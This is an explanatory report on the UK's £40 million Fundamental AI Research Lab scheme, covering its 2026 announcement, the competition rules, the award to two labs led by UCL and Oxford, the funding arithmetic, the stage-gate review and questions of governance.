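# The UK's £40 million Fundamental AI Research Lab

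## What did the government announce in March 2026, and what came of it?

The Fundamental AI Research Lab is a British public research scheme that pays university scientists to look for new ways of building artificial intelligence. The UK government announced it on 4 March 2026, offering up to £40 million over six years and free use of public supercomputers, and invited researchers to bid to run it. The plan was for one lab, but in June the funders picked two: the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), under University College London (UCL), and the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), under the University of Oxford. They will share up to £60 million, though most of that depends on a later review.

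Ministers, officials and the labs' directors have claimed that university researchers funded by the scheme can find things that commercial AI labs will not. They have also claimed that the research will make Britain less dependent on a handful of AI companies, most of them American.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was the ministry responsible for AI until July 2026, announced the lab. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the national public research funder and consists of seven research councils and two other agencies. One of those councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), funds subjects such as computer science and mathematics and runs the scheme. The AI Research Resource is a group of publicly funded AI supercomputers open to researchers and selected companies.

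### The announcement of 4 March

DSIT made the announcement in a press release, *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*. The release valued the supercomputer time at "tens of millions of pounds", so a good part of the package is computing rather than cash. It also described the £40 million as confirmed that day, although most of the money was conditional from the start under the terms of the competition.

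The lab's stated purpose was to fix persistent faults in current AI systems, and DSIT named hallucination (fluent but false statements), unreliable memory and unpredictable reasoning. It wanted researchers to rethink how AI works instead of relying on scaling, which means training larger models of a known kind with more data and computing power. DSIT admitted that such work often fails. It also listed possible benefits if the work succeeds, including earlier medical diagnoses and more resilient infrastructure, but gave no date or measure for any of them.

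The release quoted three people in support of the scheme. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called it "a long-term investment in the brilliant minds" who would keep the UK ahead. Part of Narayan's argument was about control. If British researchers make the breakthroughs, Narayan said, "we can make sure our values are baked in from the outset". That does not necessarily follow, because UKRI expects the lab to make its code and data as open as possible, and anyone abroad can then build on the results with other values in mind.

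Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and one of DSIT's AI ambassadors, said that fundamental research was key to AI reaching its potential and that Britain had the talent for it. Hadsell chaired the panel that assessed the bids but does not run the lab. David Barber of UCL leads SOFAIR, and Jakob Foerster of Oxford leads BOLD. Kedar Pandya, who heads EPSRC's Strategy Directorate, argued that British universities' research and people underpin today's AI systems and will power the next ones.

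A line about Britain becoming "the home for the next leaps for fundamental AI research" is quoted with the announcement but is not in the release. It most likely comes from an interview that Narayan gave to Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times. Ground News' *Government to Create New Lab to Keep UK in the Fast Lane* (2026) summarises her report on the lab but does not include the line. BOL News' *UK unveils £40M frontier AI lab to strengthen tech independence* paraphrases Narayan as expressing the same hope and adding that leading researchers could work in Britain without heavy influence from government or large corporations. The sentiment is probably Narayan's, but the exact wording is unconfirmed.

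A comparison with ARIA also seems to come from Murgia's report. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British body for high-risk research, inspired by the American defence research agency DARPA. The new lab resembles ARIA more in ambition than in how it is run. ARIA works outside UKRI, while the lab is funded by a UKRI grant, with a peer-review panel, progress updates every six months and an EPSRC seat on its leadership board.

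### Why "frontier AI lab" is the wrong name

BOL News called the scheme a "frontier AI lab", and BTW Media's *UK government launches £40m frontier AI laboratory to accelerate advanced research* also uses the label. A frontier lab usually means a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the largest and most capable general-purpose models. DSIT's release uses the word "frontier" once, in describing Hadsell's job at Google.

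The government is funding fundamental research, also called blue-sky research, which studies how AI works and could work without a set product or application in view. For example, a mathematician might study why a network forgets what it learned last week and whether a different design would prevent this. Such work may not produce a usable system for years, unlike scaling, where a company might train its next model on twice as much data. UKRI argues for fundamental research by pointing out that today's AI rests on decades of curiosity-driven work in mathematics, computer science, neuroscience and linguistics.

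In its call for bids, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, UKRI asked for research in areas "not currently pursued by commercial AI labs" because the work is too early or too risky, and told bidders not to duplicate what industrial frontier labs emphasise. One of the scheme's five aims is to attract investment from frontier labs, which suggests that the new lab is not meant to compete with them. Applicants based solely in a company could not bid.

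The boundary between fundamental and commercial research is less clear than the definitions suggest. UKRI also wants the lab to move its discoveries towards the market and to bring in substantial money or resources from industry. Companies do fundamental research too. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. Much of the case for the scheme depends on whether there is important work that companies leave undone, which is an open question.

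Still, the name affects how people judge the result. Anyone who expects a British rival to the largest commercial models will conclude that the scheme has failed, whatever the two labs discover. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026), which reported on the winners in June, correctly described the premise that Britain cannot compete with the big technology companies on money and computing power, so it is trying a different approach.

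### The strategy behind the lab

Less than a fortnight before the announcement, UKRI had published its first AI strategy, and DSIT presented the lab as an early step in carrying it out. The strategy directs £1.6 billion to the AI sector over four years, which UKRI describes as its biggest single area of investment for 2026 to 2030. The lab's £40 million is 2.5% of that sum, and the later figure of £60 million is just under 4%, though the comparison is loose because the lab's funding runs for six years.

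UKRI divides the strategy into six priority areas:

- technology development and "future foundations"
- the use of AI in scientific research
- skills and talent
- innovation and adoption across the economy
- responsible and trustworthy AI
- data and computing infrastructure

The lab belongs mainly to the first, where UKRI promises to invest at scale in the mathematics, computer science and engineering that underpin new AI systems. UKRI generally argues that public money can address market failures, meaning useful work that private firms do not find worth paying for. Early-stage research with no product attached is a standard example.

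There is some tension between the strategy and the lab, though. UKRI wants Britain to lead the world by 2031 in explainable AI, whose decisions people can inspect; systems that keep a human in the loop; agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself; edge computing, which runs AI on local devices rather than in distant data centres; and models that use less energy. The call for the lab set no research priorities beyond novelty. The winners' plans are still fairly close to UKRI's list. SOFAIR plans models that run on widely available hardware, and BOLD has made human-centred AI one of its three themes. This may be a coincidence, or the bidders may have correctly judged what the funder wanted.

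Several of the investments that UKRI listed under the £1.6 billion strategy had been announced before February, including up to £250 million for the AI Research Resource and up to £137 million for AI in science. The lab was a new commitment, and UKRI later called the two winners the first major investment under the strategy.

### From one planned lab to two

EPSRC staff were instructed to deliver the scheme "at pace" with DSIT, according to UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* (2026), a routine check on whether a funding scheme disadvantages particular groups. EPSRC signed the form on 24 February. Once DSIT had confirmed its share of the funding, EPSRC told a selected group of universities about the competition a week before publishing it. The competition was already open when ministers announced the lab. UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab Intent to Apply* (2026), a form for prospective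 bidders, lists 2 March as the opening date.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | UKRI publishes its AI strategy |
| 2 March | UKRI opens the competition |
| 4 March | DSIT announces the lab |
| 31 March | Applications close |
| 16–17 April | Dates set for the panel's interviews with bidders |
| 1 May | Planned start of the grant |
| 23 June | UKRI names SOFAIR and BOLD as the winners |
| 20–21 July | The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolishes DSIT |
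| September | BOLD holds its launch in Oxford |
| Autumn | Period in which UKRI planned to assess both labs for further funding |
| Start of February 2027 | Date by which UKRI originally aimed to give the result |

The 1 May date was a target in the call, though some accounts treat it as the day the lab opened. UKRI did not name the winners until 23 June, which would have been Alan Turing's 114th birthday.

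The call had promised a single award, but by then the scheme had grown to two labs and its funding had risen from £40 million to up to £60 million. UKRI attributed both changes to the "significant opportunity" that the competition had revealed. On average, each lab can expect up to £30 million, less than the single lab would have received.

The official reasons for the scheme had also changed. In March DSIT wrote about breakthroughs and faults in current models, while the trade press raised the theme of independence. Tech.eu's *UK government commits £40M to discover AI “breakthroughs” in new AI lab*, for example, presented the lab as a way to improve Britain's "sovereign AI credentials". UKRI took up the theme in June, when it listed less reliance on large technology providers among the goals.

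### A new prime minister and the end of DSIT

Four weeks after the winners' announcement, the government was abolishing DSIT, the ministry that had launched the scheme. Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July and reorganised the government within days. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, left the government on 20 July, as Young (2026) reported in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*. Jonathan Reynolds returned as business secretary with science added to the job, according to Jones (2026) in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*. DSIT merged with the business department and responsibility for "digital" went to the culture department, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported the next day.

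Narayan, however, remained a minister. Government announcements from August and October still name Narayan as one, and the October announcement gives the title of AI minister. SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* lists the appointment of "a new AI minister" among Burnham's changes, but perhaps the post was new rather than the person. It is less clear which department now holds the AI brief. The August announcement, Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026), came jointly from the Cabinet Office, the business department and Narayan. Narayan is therefore the minister for AI and Reynolds has science, and the lab's work overlaps both briefs.

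Burnham was willing to cancel technology projects that Starmer had started. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described the complete abandonment of a national digital identity scheme that week. There is no sign that the lab met the same fate. BOLD launched in September at an event attended by more than 350 researchers, innovators and policymakers, according to the University of Oxford. By then it was recruiting partners and fellows.

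The new government has also kept spending on AI. In October the chancellor, John Healey, announced a package worth hundreds of millions of pounds (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It includes an additional £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. This is separate from the funding of up to £60 million for the two labs.

The reorganisation could still matter in small ways. UKRI had planned for the winning team to meet EPSRC and DSIT at least monthly until the review, and for DSIT to have a place on the lab's advisory board. Officials from a successor department have presumably taken over DSIT's role, and their new ministers did not design the scheme. If UKRI has kept to its timetable, in early December 2026 both labs are still working on their initial awards of around £8 million each, and the decision on the remaining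 funding is due within about two months.

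## Who could apply, and how were the winners chosen?

Bidders had about four weeks, from 2 March to 4pm on 31 March. EPSRC would only accept a full bid if the lead organisation had sent in a notice of intent by 16 March. UKRI explained on the notice form that the notices helped EPSRC plan who should sit on the panel. The form included a question about planned partners, and on Friday 13 March, three days before the notices were due, UKRI clarified that the answers were not binding.

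Researchers at the University of Cambridge had nine days to express interest. According to *EPSRC Fundamental AI Research Lab call*, a notice from C2D3, the university's data science centre, they had to email the team coordinating Cambridge's application by 11 March. The team then had 20 days to prepare a bid. Cambridge is now a partner in SOFAIR.

EPSRC scheduled two days of interviews in mid-April, about two weeks after the deadline, and wanted the grant to start two weeks after that. Each bidder could send four people: the academic lead, the training lead, a senior figure such as a vice-chancellor, and one other. EPSRC could also ask for written reviews, which bidders would see in advance and could answer at the interview. Bidders could use generative AI to prepare their applications, but panellists could not use it, even to correct their spelling, because UKRI thinks these tools could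 compromise the confidentiality of applicants' ideas.

### The rules for bidders

A researcher could be named on only one bid. An organisation could lead only one, but a university could also join a bid led by another university. Oxford and UCL each lead one of the winning labs and are partners in the other.

Every bid needed at least one organisation with the power to award degrees. For the first three days, the lead organisation also had to be a university, but on 5 March UKRI changed the wording to "research organisation", which allowed an independent institute to lead a bid if it included a university. The change may have affected who applied, but universities lead both winning labs.

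UKRI required the lead organisation to have a considerable record in fundamental AI research, a defined AI strategy, a supportive training environment and evidence that it could attract support from industry. UKRI advised organisations to apply only if they fully met the criteria, which probably only a small number of British universities did.

At the first stage, bidders could not include project partners, UKRI's term for outside organisations, such as companies or charities, that contribute money or other help. They could describe existing relationships in the text, but formal commitments had to wait for the second stage. This left most collaborators abroad without a formal place in the bids. UKRI allowed foreign researchers to be co-leads only under its agreements with the Research Council of Norway and IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, and told bidders to list everyone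 else abroad as project partners. UKRI still wants the winning labs to recruit from other countries.

### What the panel had to judge

The main part of each bid was a four-page document on the lab's vision and approach, with an extra page for a diagram of the work plan. Bidders had to present a single vision that could shape how AI models develop. They also had to explain how they would set up the lab in six months, spend the first 18 months' funding and use the supercomputer time. Alongside the document, they submitted up to 7,000 words of further answers.

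| Criterion | Rank | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and approach | Primary | Four pages, plus a work plan |
| Applicant and team capability | Primary | 2,000 words |
| Support from the host organisation | Secondary major | 1,000 words |
| Training environment | Secondary major | 1,000 words |
| Co-creation and stakeholder engagement | Secondary | 1,000 words |
| Resources and cost | Secondary | 1,000 words |
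| Ethics and responsible research | Secondary | 500 words |
| Doctoral students | Secondary | 500 words |

UKRI said these criteria were weighted but didn't give the weights, so it is unclear how far a brilliant research idea could make up for, say, a thin training plan. Teams had to describe their record as a narrative of contributions rather than in a conventional CV. The host's vice-chancellor or equivalent had to approve its statement of support, which had to cover how the host would protect staff time for the lab.

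Ethics ranked low at this stage. Bidders had 500 words to discuss risks such as misuse and accidental harm, or to explain why their work raised no ethical issues. EPSRC planned to look at responsible research in more depth at the stage gate, the later review that decides whether a lab gets the rest of its money. This approach is reasonable for a grant whose first months go largely on hiring and planning, but it carries some risk because UKRI also wants the labs to publish code and data as openly as possible, and a lab cannot take back a method after publishing it.

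EPSRC let bidders choose their own topics, explaining that the field was too broad to do otherwise. The panel therefore had to compare bids that might have had little in common, and work out which ones proposed research that companies were not already pursuing.

UKRI wanted research that was too early or too risky for companies, but it also asked assessors to check that each plan was feasible and comprehensively identified the risks to delivery. The panel also had to reconcile these demands. Established teams with careful plans do well on such a test, but a very unusual idea might not, even if it were the better investment.

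### Was Raia Hadsell the right person to chair the panel?

The best argument for Hadsell is that the panel needed someone who knew what companies were doing, because AI companies publish only part of their research. Hadsell has worked at DeepMind since 2014 and leads its frontier AI efforts, so she was better placed than most academics to know which ideas the large labs had already tried or abandoned. Without that knowledge, the panel might have funded work that Google had finished a year earlier. An academic chair could have had conflicts of interest too, since many of the country's leading AI researchers work at universities that were likely to bid.

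But Hadsell's employer, DeepMind, has an interest in the outcome. The new labs may compete with it for researchers. They may also want its money, because UKRI hopes the scheme will attract investment from frontier labs. As chair of the panel, Hadsell presumably saw confidential plans for research that might one day rival Google's. These are good reasons to want to know what safeguards were in place, though they are not evidence that Hadsell treated any bid unfairly.

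Hadsell's government role as an AI ambassador adds little to the concern. Ministers appoint people to the post directly. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) reproduces a December 2025 answer in which Ian Murray, then a DSIT minister, put Hadsell's commitment at two days a year, from 21 November 2025 to 21 November 2026. The question also asked about pay, but Murray gave no figure for anybody, so his answer does not show whether the post was paid. Two days of interviews would have used up the year's commitment, which suggests that chairing the panel was a separate job.

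UKRI's general *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors, reviewers and panellists* requires panellists to declare any actual or perceived conflict of interest. They may then lose access to some of the application papers or have to leave the room during a discussion. UKRI's *Conflicts of interests* adds that even a perceived conflict can damage the funder's reputation, though having one does not necessarily imply wrongdoing.

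Ministerial appointees have similar duties. HM Treasury's *Financial Services AI Champions Terms of Reference* requires two other advisers to declare conflicts "in the usual way for direct ministerial appointments", so Hadsell presumably had to do the same. The government has also published terms for another adviser that bar the adviser from decisions in which they have a financial interest. There does not seem to be an equivalent document for Hadsell, and DSIT did not mention any safeguards when it announced her as chair.

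These rules work best when the conflict concerns one bid, for example if a panellist used to work with the applicant. That panellist can leave the room while the others decide. Hadsell's conflict, if it was one, applied to every bid, because each had to propose something that companies like DeepMind were not doing. The better protection is that Hadsell did not decide alone, since the panel made a recommendation and EPSRC took the final decision. EPSRC's *EDI in our business as usual work*, which describes its usual practices on equality, diversity and inclusion, lists silent scoring at interviews. If panellists score before hearing one another's views, a chair has less influence over the result.

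Members of Parliament have objected to a similar overlap involving Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA and took a role with Anthropic. In a letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest", since ARIA spends public money on AI research. Clifford's case is more serious than Hadsell's in one respect, because he has a continuing role at the head of a whole agency, while Hadsell chaired one competition.

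EPSRC's executive chair, Charlotte Deane, is also a professor of statistics at Oxford, which has a place in both labs (University of Oxford, *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*, 2026). Research councils need leaders who understand research, and such people often come from large universities. It is not clear what part, if any, Deane played in the decision. But EPSRC had the final say, so her link to Oxford deserves at least as much attention as Hadsell's job at Google.

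### Was four weeks long enough?

The harshest description of the timetable, "excessively compressed", comes from a second-hand report. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK Plans £40M State-Backed AI Research Lab to Challenge U.S. and China* attributes the phrase to Research Professional News, a news service for research managers, but does not name a critic.

Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s three-day research grant call ‘unfair on applicants’* (2026) provides better evidence. Kirsty Grainger, a former head of strategy at UKRI who now runs research services at the University of Bath, complained mainly about a wind energy competition that gave bidders three working days. She cited the AI lab as another call that broke UKRI's guidance to keep competitions open for at least eight weeks. She argued that short deadlines are unfair and may also lower the quality of the competition by keeping out the best teams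 and ideas.

Grainger blamed the way the government funds research councils, which often learn their budgets late and cannot carry unspent money into the next financial year, so they rush to launch competitions. Grainger was talking about UKRI in general, but the explanation partly fits this case, because EPSRC had to wait for DSIT to confirm its share before it could tell universities about the lab.

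UKRI replied that external or strategic factors sometimes require a shorter window, and that it then expects staff to reduce the harm, for example by announcing the competition early. EPSRC makes a similar exception for an "urgent business requirement". So whether the lab's timetable broke the guidance depends on whether there was a real need to hurry.

EPSRC knew that the timetable would put some people at a disadvantage. Its equality impact assessment, signed in February, listed people with caring responsibilities, people who were pregnant or on parental leave, and people observing religious festivals. Eid al-Fitr, Passover and Easter all fell between the opening of the competition and the interviews. EPSRC concluded that the effects "cannot be fully mitigated" because of "required strategic timescales". It chose to proceed with caution, the option on UKRI's form for cases with no other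 proportionate way to go ahead. The form also offered the options of changing or stopping the activity. UKRI added the assessment to the competition's web page on 16 March, the deadline for notices of intent.

EPSRC's remedies were of mixed value. Hybrid interviews saved applicants a journey, which helps disabled people and carers. But the early warning to some universities, which was meant to make the rush fairer, gave a head start to institutions that probably needed it least. EPSRC warned its "strategic framework universities" in the week before the competition opened, which could have lengthened their preparation time by up to a quarter. The assessment does not name these universities, but they are likely to be large ones that already win a lot of EPSRC funding.

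EPSRC's main defence was the two-stage design. It judged only the vision and the team's ability at first and left the detail on partnerships, ethics and equality until the stage gate, which allowed a much simpler application. This did reduce the work, and four pages is short for a scheme of this size. However, only the winners of the first stage can enter the second, so a good team that could not put a bid together in March gets no other chance to lead a lab under the scheme. It can only hope to join one of the winners, which UKRI encourages.

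EPSRC hurried because of the planned start on 1 May, which it described in the assessment as its "current ambition". UKRI did not name the winners until more than seven weeks after that date. Keeping the competition open for eight weeks would have added only four weeks. EPSRC could not have known in March that the timetable would slip, and the decision to fund a second lab may have caused some of the delay. Even so, it is hard to see what applicants or the public gained from the short deadline.

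### How closely does the scheme follow ARIA?

The main difference from ARIA is who chooses the projects. EPSRC used a committee, whereas ARIA relies on programme directors, who are usually scientists or engineers on fixed-term contracts. Each director develops a view of what a field is missing, designs a programme around it, and has wide freedom to choose projects and drop those that disappoint. The idea is that one well-informed person will sometimes back a proposal that would divide a committee.

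ARIA also made smaller, shorter awards than EPSRC. ARIA's *AI Scientist* describes a competition for short exploratory projects on AI systems that plan and carry out experiments. ARIA received 245 applications and funded 12, or about 5%, at an average of £500,000 each. It described the winners as a mix of frontier organisations and "ambitious new entrants". A new entrant would have struggled in EPSRC's competition, where the lead organisation needed a long record and EPSRC funded two large teams, with funding that could last six years.

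There are two similarities with ARIA. It also doubled its budget after seeing the applications, from £3 million to £6 million. The way BOLD plans to work internally may also resemble ARIA's approach. Samson Donick, a doctoral student who helped to find industry support for the lab, told the University of Oxford that BOLD would test many early ideas quickly and scale up the most promising. If Foerster and the other leaders are free to do that, they will have much of the discretion that ARIA gives to a programme director, though EPSRC could still end the funding at the stage gate.

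### Why did UKRI fund two labs?

UKRI has said little about why it made two awards, beyond the "significant opportunity" it mentioned in June. *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*, from the UK government, gives almost the same reason: "the scale of opportunity for the UK". Neither statement explains whether the panel found the top two bids too close to separate or whether ministers found more money.

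EPSRC's normal procedure suggests how it may have happened. EPSRC's *What happens after you submit your proposal* explains that a panel ranks the bids and staff then fund them in that order until the money runs out. A bigger budget may have let EPSRC fund the second bid on the list too. EPSRC had also reserved the right to consider the "strategic context" as well as quality, so it might have picked two bids that complemented each other. SOFAIR concentrates on new designs for AI models and BOLD on new ways for them to learn, which fits either explanation.

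UKRI's announcement of the winners did not include the number of bids or their ranking. That information may be on EPSRC's online dashboard of panel meeting outcomes, which was last updated on 3 November. According to EPSRC's guide to its funding data, the dashboard is also meant to show who sat on each panel and how an application compared with the others. Those details would help to show whether the second award went to a close runner-up, and who besides Hadsell made the recommendation.

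There is a good case for two labs if the research is as risky as UKRI intended. Most ideas of this kind fail, and two teams with different approaches probably have a better chance than one of finding something that works, even if each gets less money.

The second award did not spread the money very widely around the UK, though. UKRI named five universities across the two labs: Oxford, Cambridge, UCL, Imperial College London and Edinburgh. None is in Wales, Northern Ireland, the Midlands or the north of England. UKRI had asked bidders to show how they would work with people in all parts of the UK, but EPSRC had marked the effect of geographical location as "n/a" in the equality assessment.

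## How is the money paid, and what must the labs do to keep it?

UKRI has so far committed about £8 million to each lab. The other £44 million depends on a second application. Even if the labs win all of it, the grants will cover only part of the research costs, and their universities will have to find the rest.

### Full economic cost

British universities price research at its full economic cost (FEC), which includes a share of buildings, administration and permanent academics' time, as well as the extra salaries and travel the project requires. UKRI usually pays 80% of the total.

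Suppose a two-year project needs £120,000 for a researcher's salary and travel, £30,000 for a professor's time, and £50,000 for offices and administration. The FEC is £200,000, so UKRI pays £160,000 and the university covers £40,000. Small grants work the same way. In another competition, UKRI caps the FEC at £602,500 and pays £482,000 of it.

Much of the university's 20% is staff time and buildings that it would be paying for anyway, rather than new cash, though a professor who spends a day a week on the lab has less time for other work. Universities often cover their share with other income, such as overseas students' fees.

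The rule also explains a confusing line in the call for bids, where UKRI describes the later research grant as "up to £40 million at 100% FEC". UKRI says it will pay up to £32 million, which is 80% of that sum, although the line looks like an offer to pay all of it. The £40 million that ministers announced in March is a different figure, and the two match only by coincidence.

### From one lab to two

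The March figure was the sum of three grants:

- a research grant for the first 18 months, with an FEC of up to £7.5 million, of which UKRI would pay £6 million
- a six-year training grant for doctoral students of up to £1.9 million, which UKRI would pay in full
- a five-year research grant, conditional on a review, with an FEC of up to £40 million, of which UKRI would pay £32 million

These come to £39.9 million. The universities would have had to cover £1.5 million of the first research grant's cost and £8 million of the second's, or £9.5 million in all.

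UKRI did not ask for matched funding beyond this 20%, and it barred panellists from giving credit for any extra that was offered. This made it harder for a rich university to buy an advantage, although each host could still describe extra support in its statement to the panel.

UKRI did not say in June how it would divide the other £44 million between the two labs, so an equal split is an assumption, though there is good evidence for BOLD's half. According to the University of Oxford's *Senior Programme Manager* (2026), a job advert from July, BOLD could receive £22 million on top of its initial £8 million. Ntumba also describes BOLD as a £30 million lab in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, an article for Imperial College. That would leave up to £30 million for SOFAIR.

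The table compares the two plans. It assumes that the 80% rule still applies and that each lab's £8 million consists of a research grant of about £6 million plus the £2 million UKRI has earmarked for doctoral students.

| | One lab (March plan) | Each of two labs (equal split) | Both labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First research grant | £6m | about £6m | about £12m |
| Training grant | £1.9m | about £2m | about £4m |
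| Second research grant, if the lab passes the review | £32m | about £22m | about £44m |
| **Total from UKRI** | **£39.9m** | **about £30m** | **about £60m** |
| Universities' share of research costs | £9.5m | about £7m | about £14m |

Each lab therefore starts with about as much money as the single lab would have had, but the second research grant is about £22 million instead of £32 million.

A lab that passes the review can probably stay at roughly its starting size on public money, but it will need other funders to grow much bigger. A £6 million grant over 18 months is worth £4 million a year, and £22 million over five years is worth £4.4 million a year, which may be no increase after inflation. The single lab would have gone up to £6.4 million a year.

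The labs can spend the first grant on researchers, software engineers, travel and secondments, but not on any piece of equipment costing more than £25,000. That rules out most of the servers used to train large models, so the labs have to rely on the public supercomputers and whatever computing their partners provide.

### The stage gate

Under the original plan, the lab would start on 1 May 2026 and submit a full proposal for the stage gate about six months later. An expert panel would then interview the team. UKRI aimed to give the result by the start of February 2027, and the five-year grant would begin on 1 May 2027, six months before the first grant was due to end.

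UKRI planned the overlap so that staff on fixed-term contracts would have at least six months' notice of whether the funding would continue, according to its equality impact assessment. A lab that fails the review would still keep its first grant for its full term and its doctoral funding for all six years.

UKRI has published little about what the panel will look for, beyond the detail on partnerships, responsible research and equality that it deferred from the first round. It told bidders it would send the winner more information. In June it said it wanted to see "early progress and robust plans" before confirming the remaining investment.

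It is also unclear how the review will work with two labs. UKRI designed it for a single winner, so the panel would only have had to decide whether to continue funding and how much to give. Now the panel could judge each lab separately, or compare them and recommend more money for the stronger one. Comparing them would give SOFAIR and BOLD a reason to compete, which would be awkward because Oxford and UCL belong to both.

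### Has the review happened?

As of early December 2026, UKRI has not published a result, and there is no public sign of whether the panel has met or either lab has passed.

In June UKRI wrote of an assessment in autumn 2026, but the call gives a later date, in February. Both could be right if the labs submit their proposals in the autumn and the panel decides over the winter, so the review is not necessarily late.

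The labs also seem to have started later than planned. BOLD's programme manager has a contract until 14 December 2027, 18 months after mid-June 2026. The first grant therefore probably began in mid-June, about a week before UKRI named the winners. The University of Edinburgh's *Post-Doctoral Research Associates (PDRAs)* (2026), an advert for SOFAIR staff, also suggests this timing. It offers 14-month contracts, which would end in mid-December 2027 if they began in mid-October 2026.

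If that is right, the labs will not reach the six-month mark until mid-December. UKRI could also take until June 2027 to decide and still give staff the notice it intended. But a decision that late would miss the planned May start for the five-year grants and leave the labs recruiting for months without knowing whether they would continue.

### Reporting and oversight

UKRI said in the call that it would add special conditions to its standard ones when it made the award. The labs' actual terms may therefore differ from those it advertised, which were:

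| Requirement | Timing |
|---|---|
| Meetings with EPSRC and DSIT | At least monthly until the stage gate |
| A plan for measuring progress, including an account of how the research should lead to benefits | First six months |
| Meetings of an independent advisory board | Every three months |
| Updates on outputs and outcomes | Every six months |
| Reports on progress, impact, plans and finances | Every year |
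| Wider reviews | Probably after three and five years |
| Final report | End of the award |

Each lab has to give EPSRC a seat on its leadership board and stay in regular contact with a UKRI officer. The advisory board might be independent of the lab's managers, but despite its name it is not independent of the government, because UKRI wanted its members to come from industry, universities and DSIT, a government department that helped to pay for the scheme.

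All this takes staff, and UKRI suggested that the lab have a manager and people in charge of finance, technology, and monitoring and evaluation. It also required at least one paid post responsible for equality, diversity and inclusion. This is not excessive for a partnership of several universities that might spend £30 million of public money, but it may feel burdensome in the first few months, when the same small group has to recruit researchers, set up the lab and write a second proposal.

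### Industry money

UKRI expects "significant" contributions from companies and other partners over the life of the award, in cash or in kind. For example, it suggested that a company could endow a professorship, top up academics' salaries or host researchers in its buildings. UKRI wants the lab to be moving towards funding itself by the end of the award, but has not set a target for how much the lab should raise.

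BOLD has made a start. According to the University of Oxford, the lab hopes to multiply the government's investment through partnerships with industry. The University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches* lists several contributors:

- Nvidia, the chipmaker, has given academic grants, computing and engineering support to the research groups behind BOLD.
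- AMD, a rival chipmaker, has signed a memorandum of understanding and plans to provide computing.
- Iconic, an entertainment AI company, and Lendable, a lending company, are paying for doctoral students.

Oxford did not say how much any of this is worth. AMD's commitment may also be less firm than Oxford suggested. Oxford wrote that AMD "will provide" computing, but the AMD executive it quoted said only that the company was "exploring" how to bring its computing, software and expertise together for the lab.

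UKRI wants the labs to follow an independent research agenda in areas that companies neglect, but also to use their partnerships to stay aware of "commercial needs and priorities". Those aims can conflict. A chipmaker may support almost any research that uses its chips, while a company that pays for a particular student may care more about the topic. The risk of conflict will probably grow towards the end of the award, when the labs have to replace public money with private money.

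### Openness and research security

UKRI expects data and code to be "as open as possible", which leaves room for exceptions. Ntumba reports that BOLD has made a more specific promise to release its training software, benchmarks, evaluation data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

The labs must also follow UKRI's rules on "trusted research", which aim to protect international collaboration from misuse. UKRI may ask a lab to identify the risks in a partnership and explain how it will reduce them, including by checking partners abroad. As a general principle, UKRI wants partnerships to be "as open as possible, and as secure as necessary".

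If security concerns arise, the labs must deal with the regulators responsible for the National Security and Investment Act. The act lets ministers examine and block deals that give someone control of a sensitive company or of an asset such as intellectual property. It could apply if a foreign buyer wanted to take over a company spun out of a lab.

Neither set of rules does much to stop somebody abroad from downloading a published model, because a download involves no partnership to check or deal to block. If a lab makes a discovery with both commercial and military uses, the important decision will be whether to publish it. UKRI did not explain in the call who would make that decision, or how.

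### Doctoral students

Each lab must support at least ten doctoral students for four years, or longer if they study part time. They can start in the 2026–27 or 2027–28 academic year. UKRI set several conditions:

- No more than half of the students it funds can be from abroad. EPSRC raised this limit from 30%.
- Each student needs a distinct and independent research topic, and the lab must be able to achieve its aims without the students.
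- The lab needs the equivalent of at least six full-time postdoctoral researchers, so that they have time to help train the students.
- Supervisors cannot charge their supervision time to the grant.
- The lab cannot move money between the research and training grants.

The training budget is enough for ten students, but not for many more. UKRI's minimum stipend for 2026–27 is £21,805 and its minimum fee rate is £5,238, so a student costs at least £27,043 a year, or about £108,000 over four years. Ten students cost just under £1.1 million. Running the training programme can take up to £350,000 more. This leaves about £470,000 of the original £1.9 million for research expenses, higher stipends or extra students. UKRI adds an allowance for future increases in fees and stipends.

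BOLD plans to recruit 18 doctoral students in its first phase. At the minimum rates, their stipends and fees alone would cost about £1.95 million, nearly all of the £2 million that UKRI has earmarked. BOLD therefore probably needs outside money, such as the student funding from Iconic and Lendable, to recruit all 18.

SOFAIR is offering four-year studentships at UCL with long visits to its partner universities, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*. The stipend is above the minimum, which should help with recruitment but means the same budget pays for fewer people.

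The limit on foreign students is a compromise between UKRI's aims of strengthening Britain's own supply of researchers and attracting the best people from elsewhere. Fees may be a bigger obstacle for foreign applicants. UKRI will pay a university only what it charges British students, so somebody else has to cover the difference or the university has to waive it.

Students are better protected from the stage gate than anyone else in the labs. UKRI pays the training grant for six years whatever the panel decides, and it asked bidders to show that they could supervise and support the students even without the second research grant. Still, students in a lab that failed the review would lose many of the postdocs who were supposed to help train them.

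### Is it sensible to review the labs so early?

Besides simplifying the first round, the stage gate limits how much the government can lose. If both labs went badly wrong, UKRI could stop after spending about £16 million instead of £60 million, and some of that would still have paid for training doctoral students.

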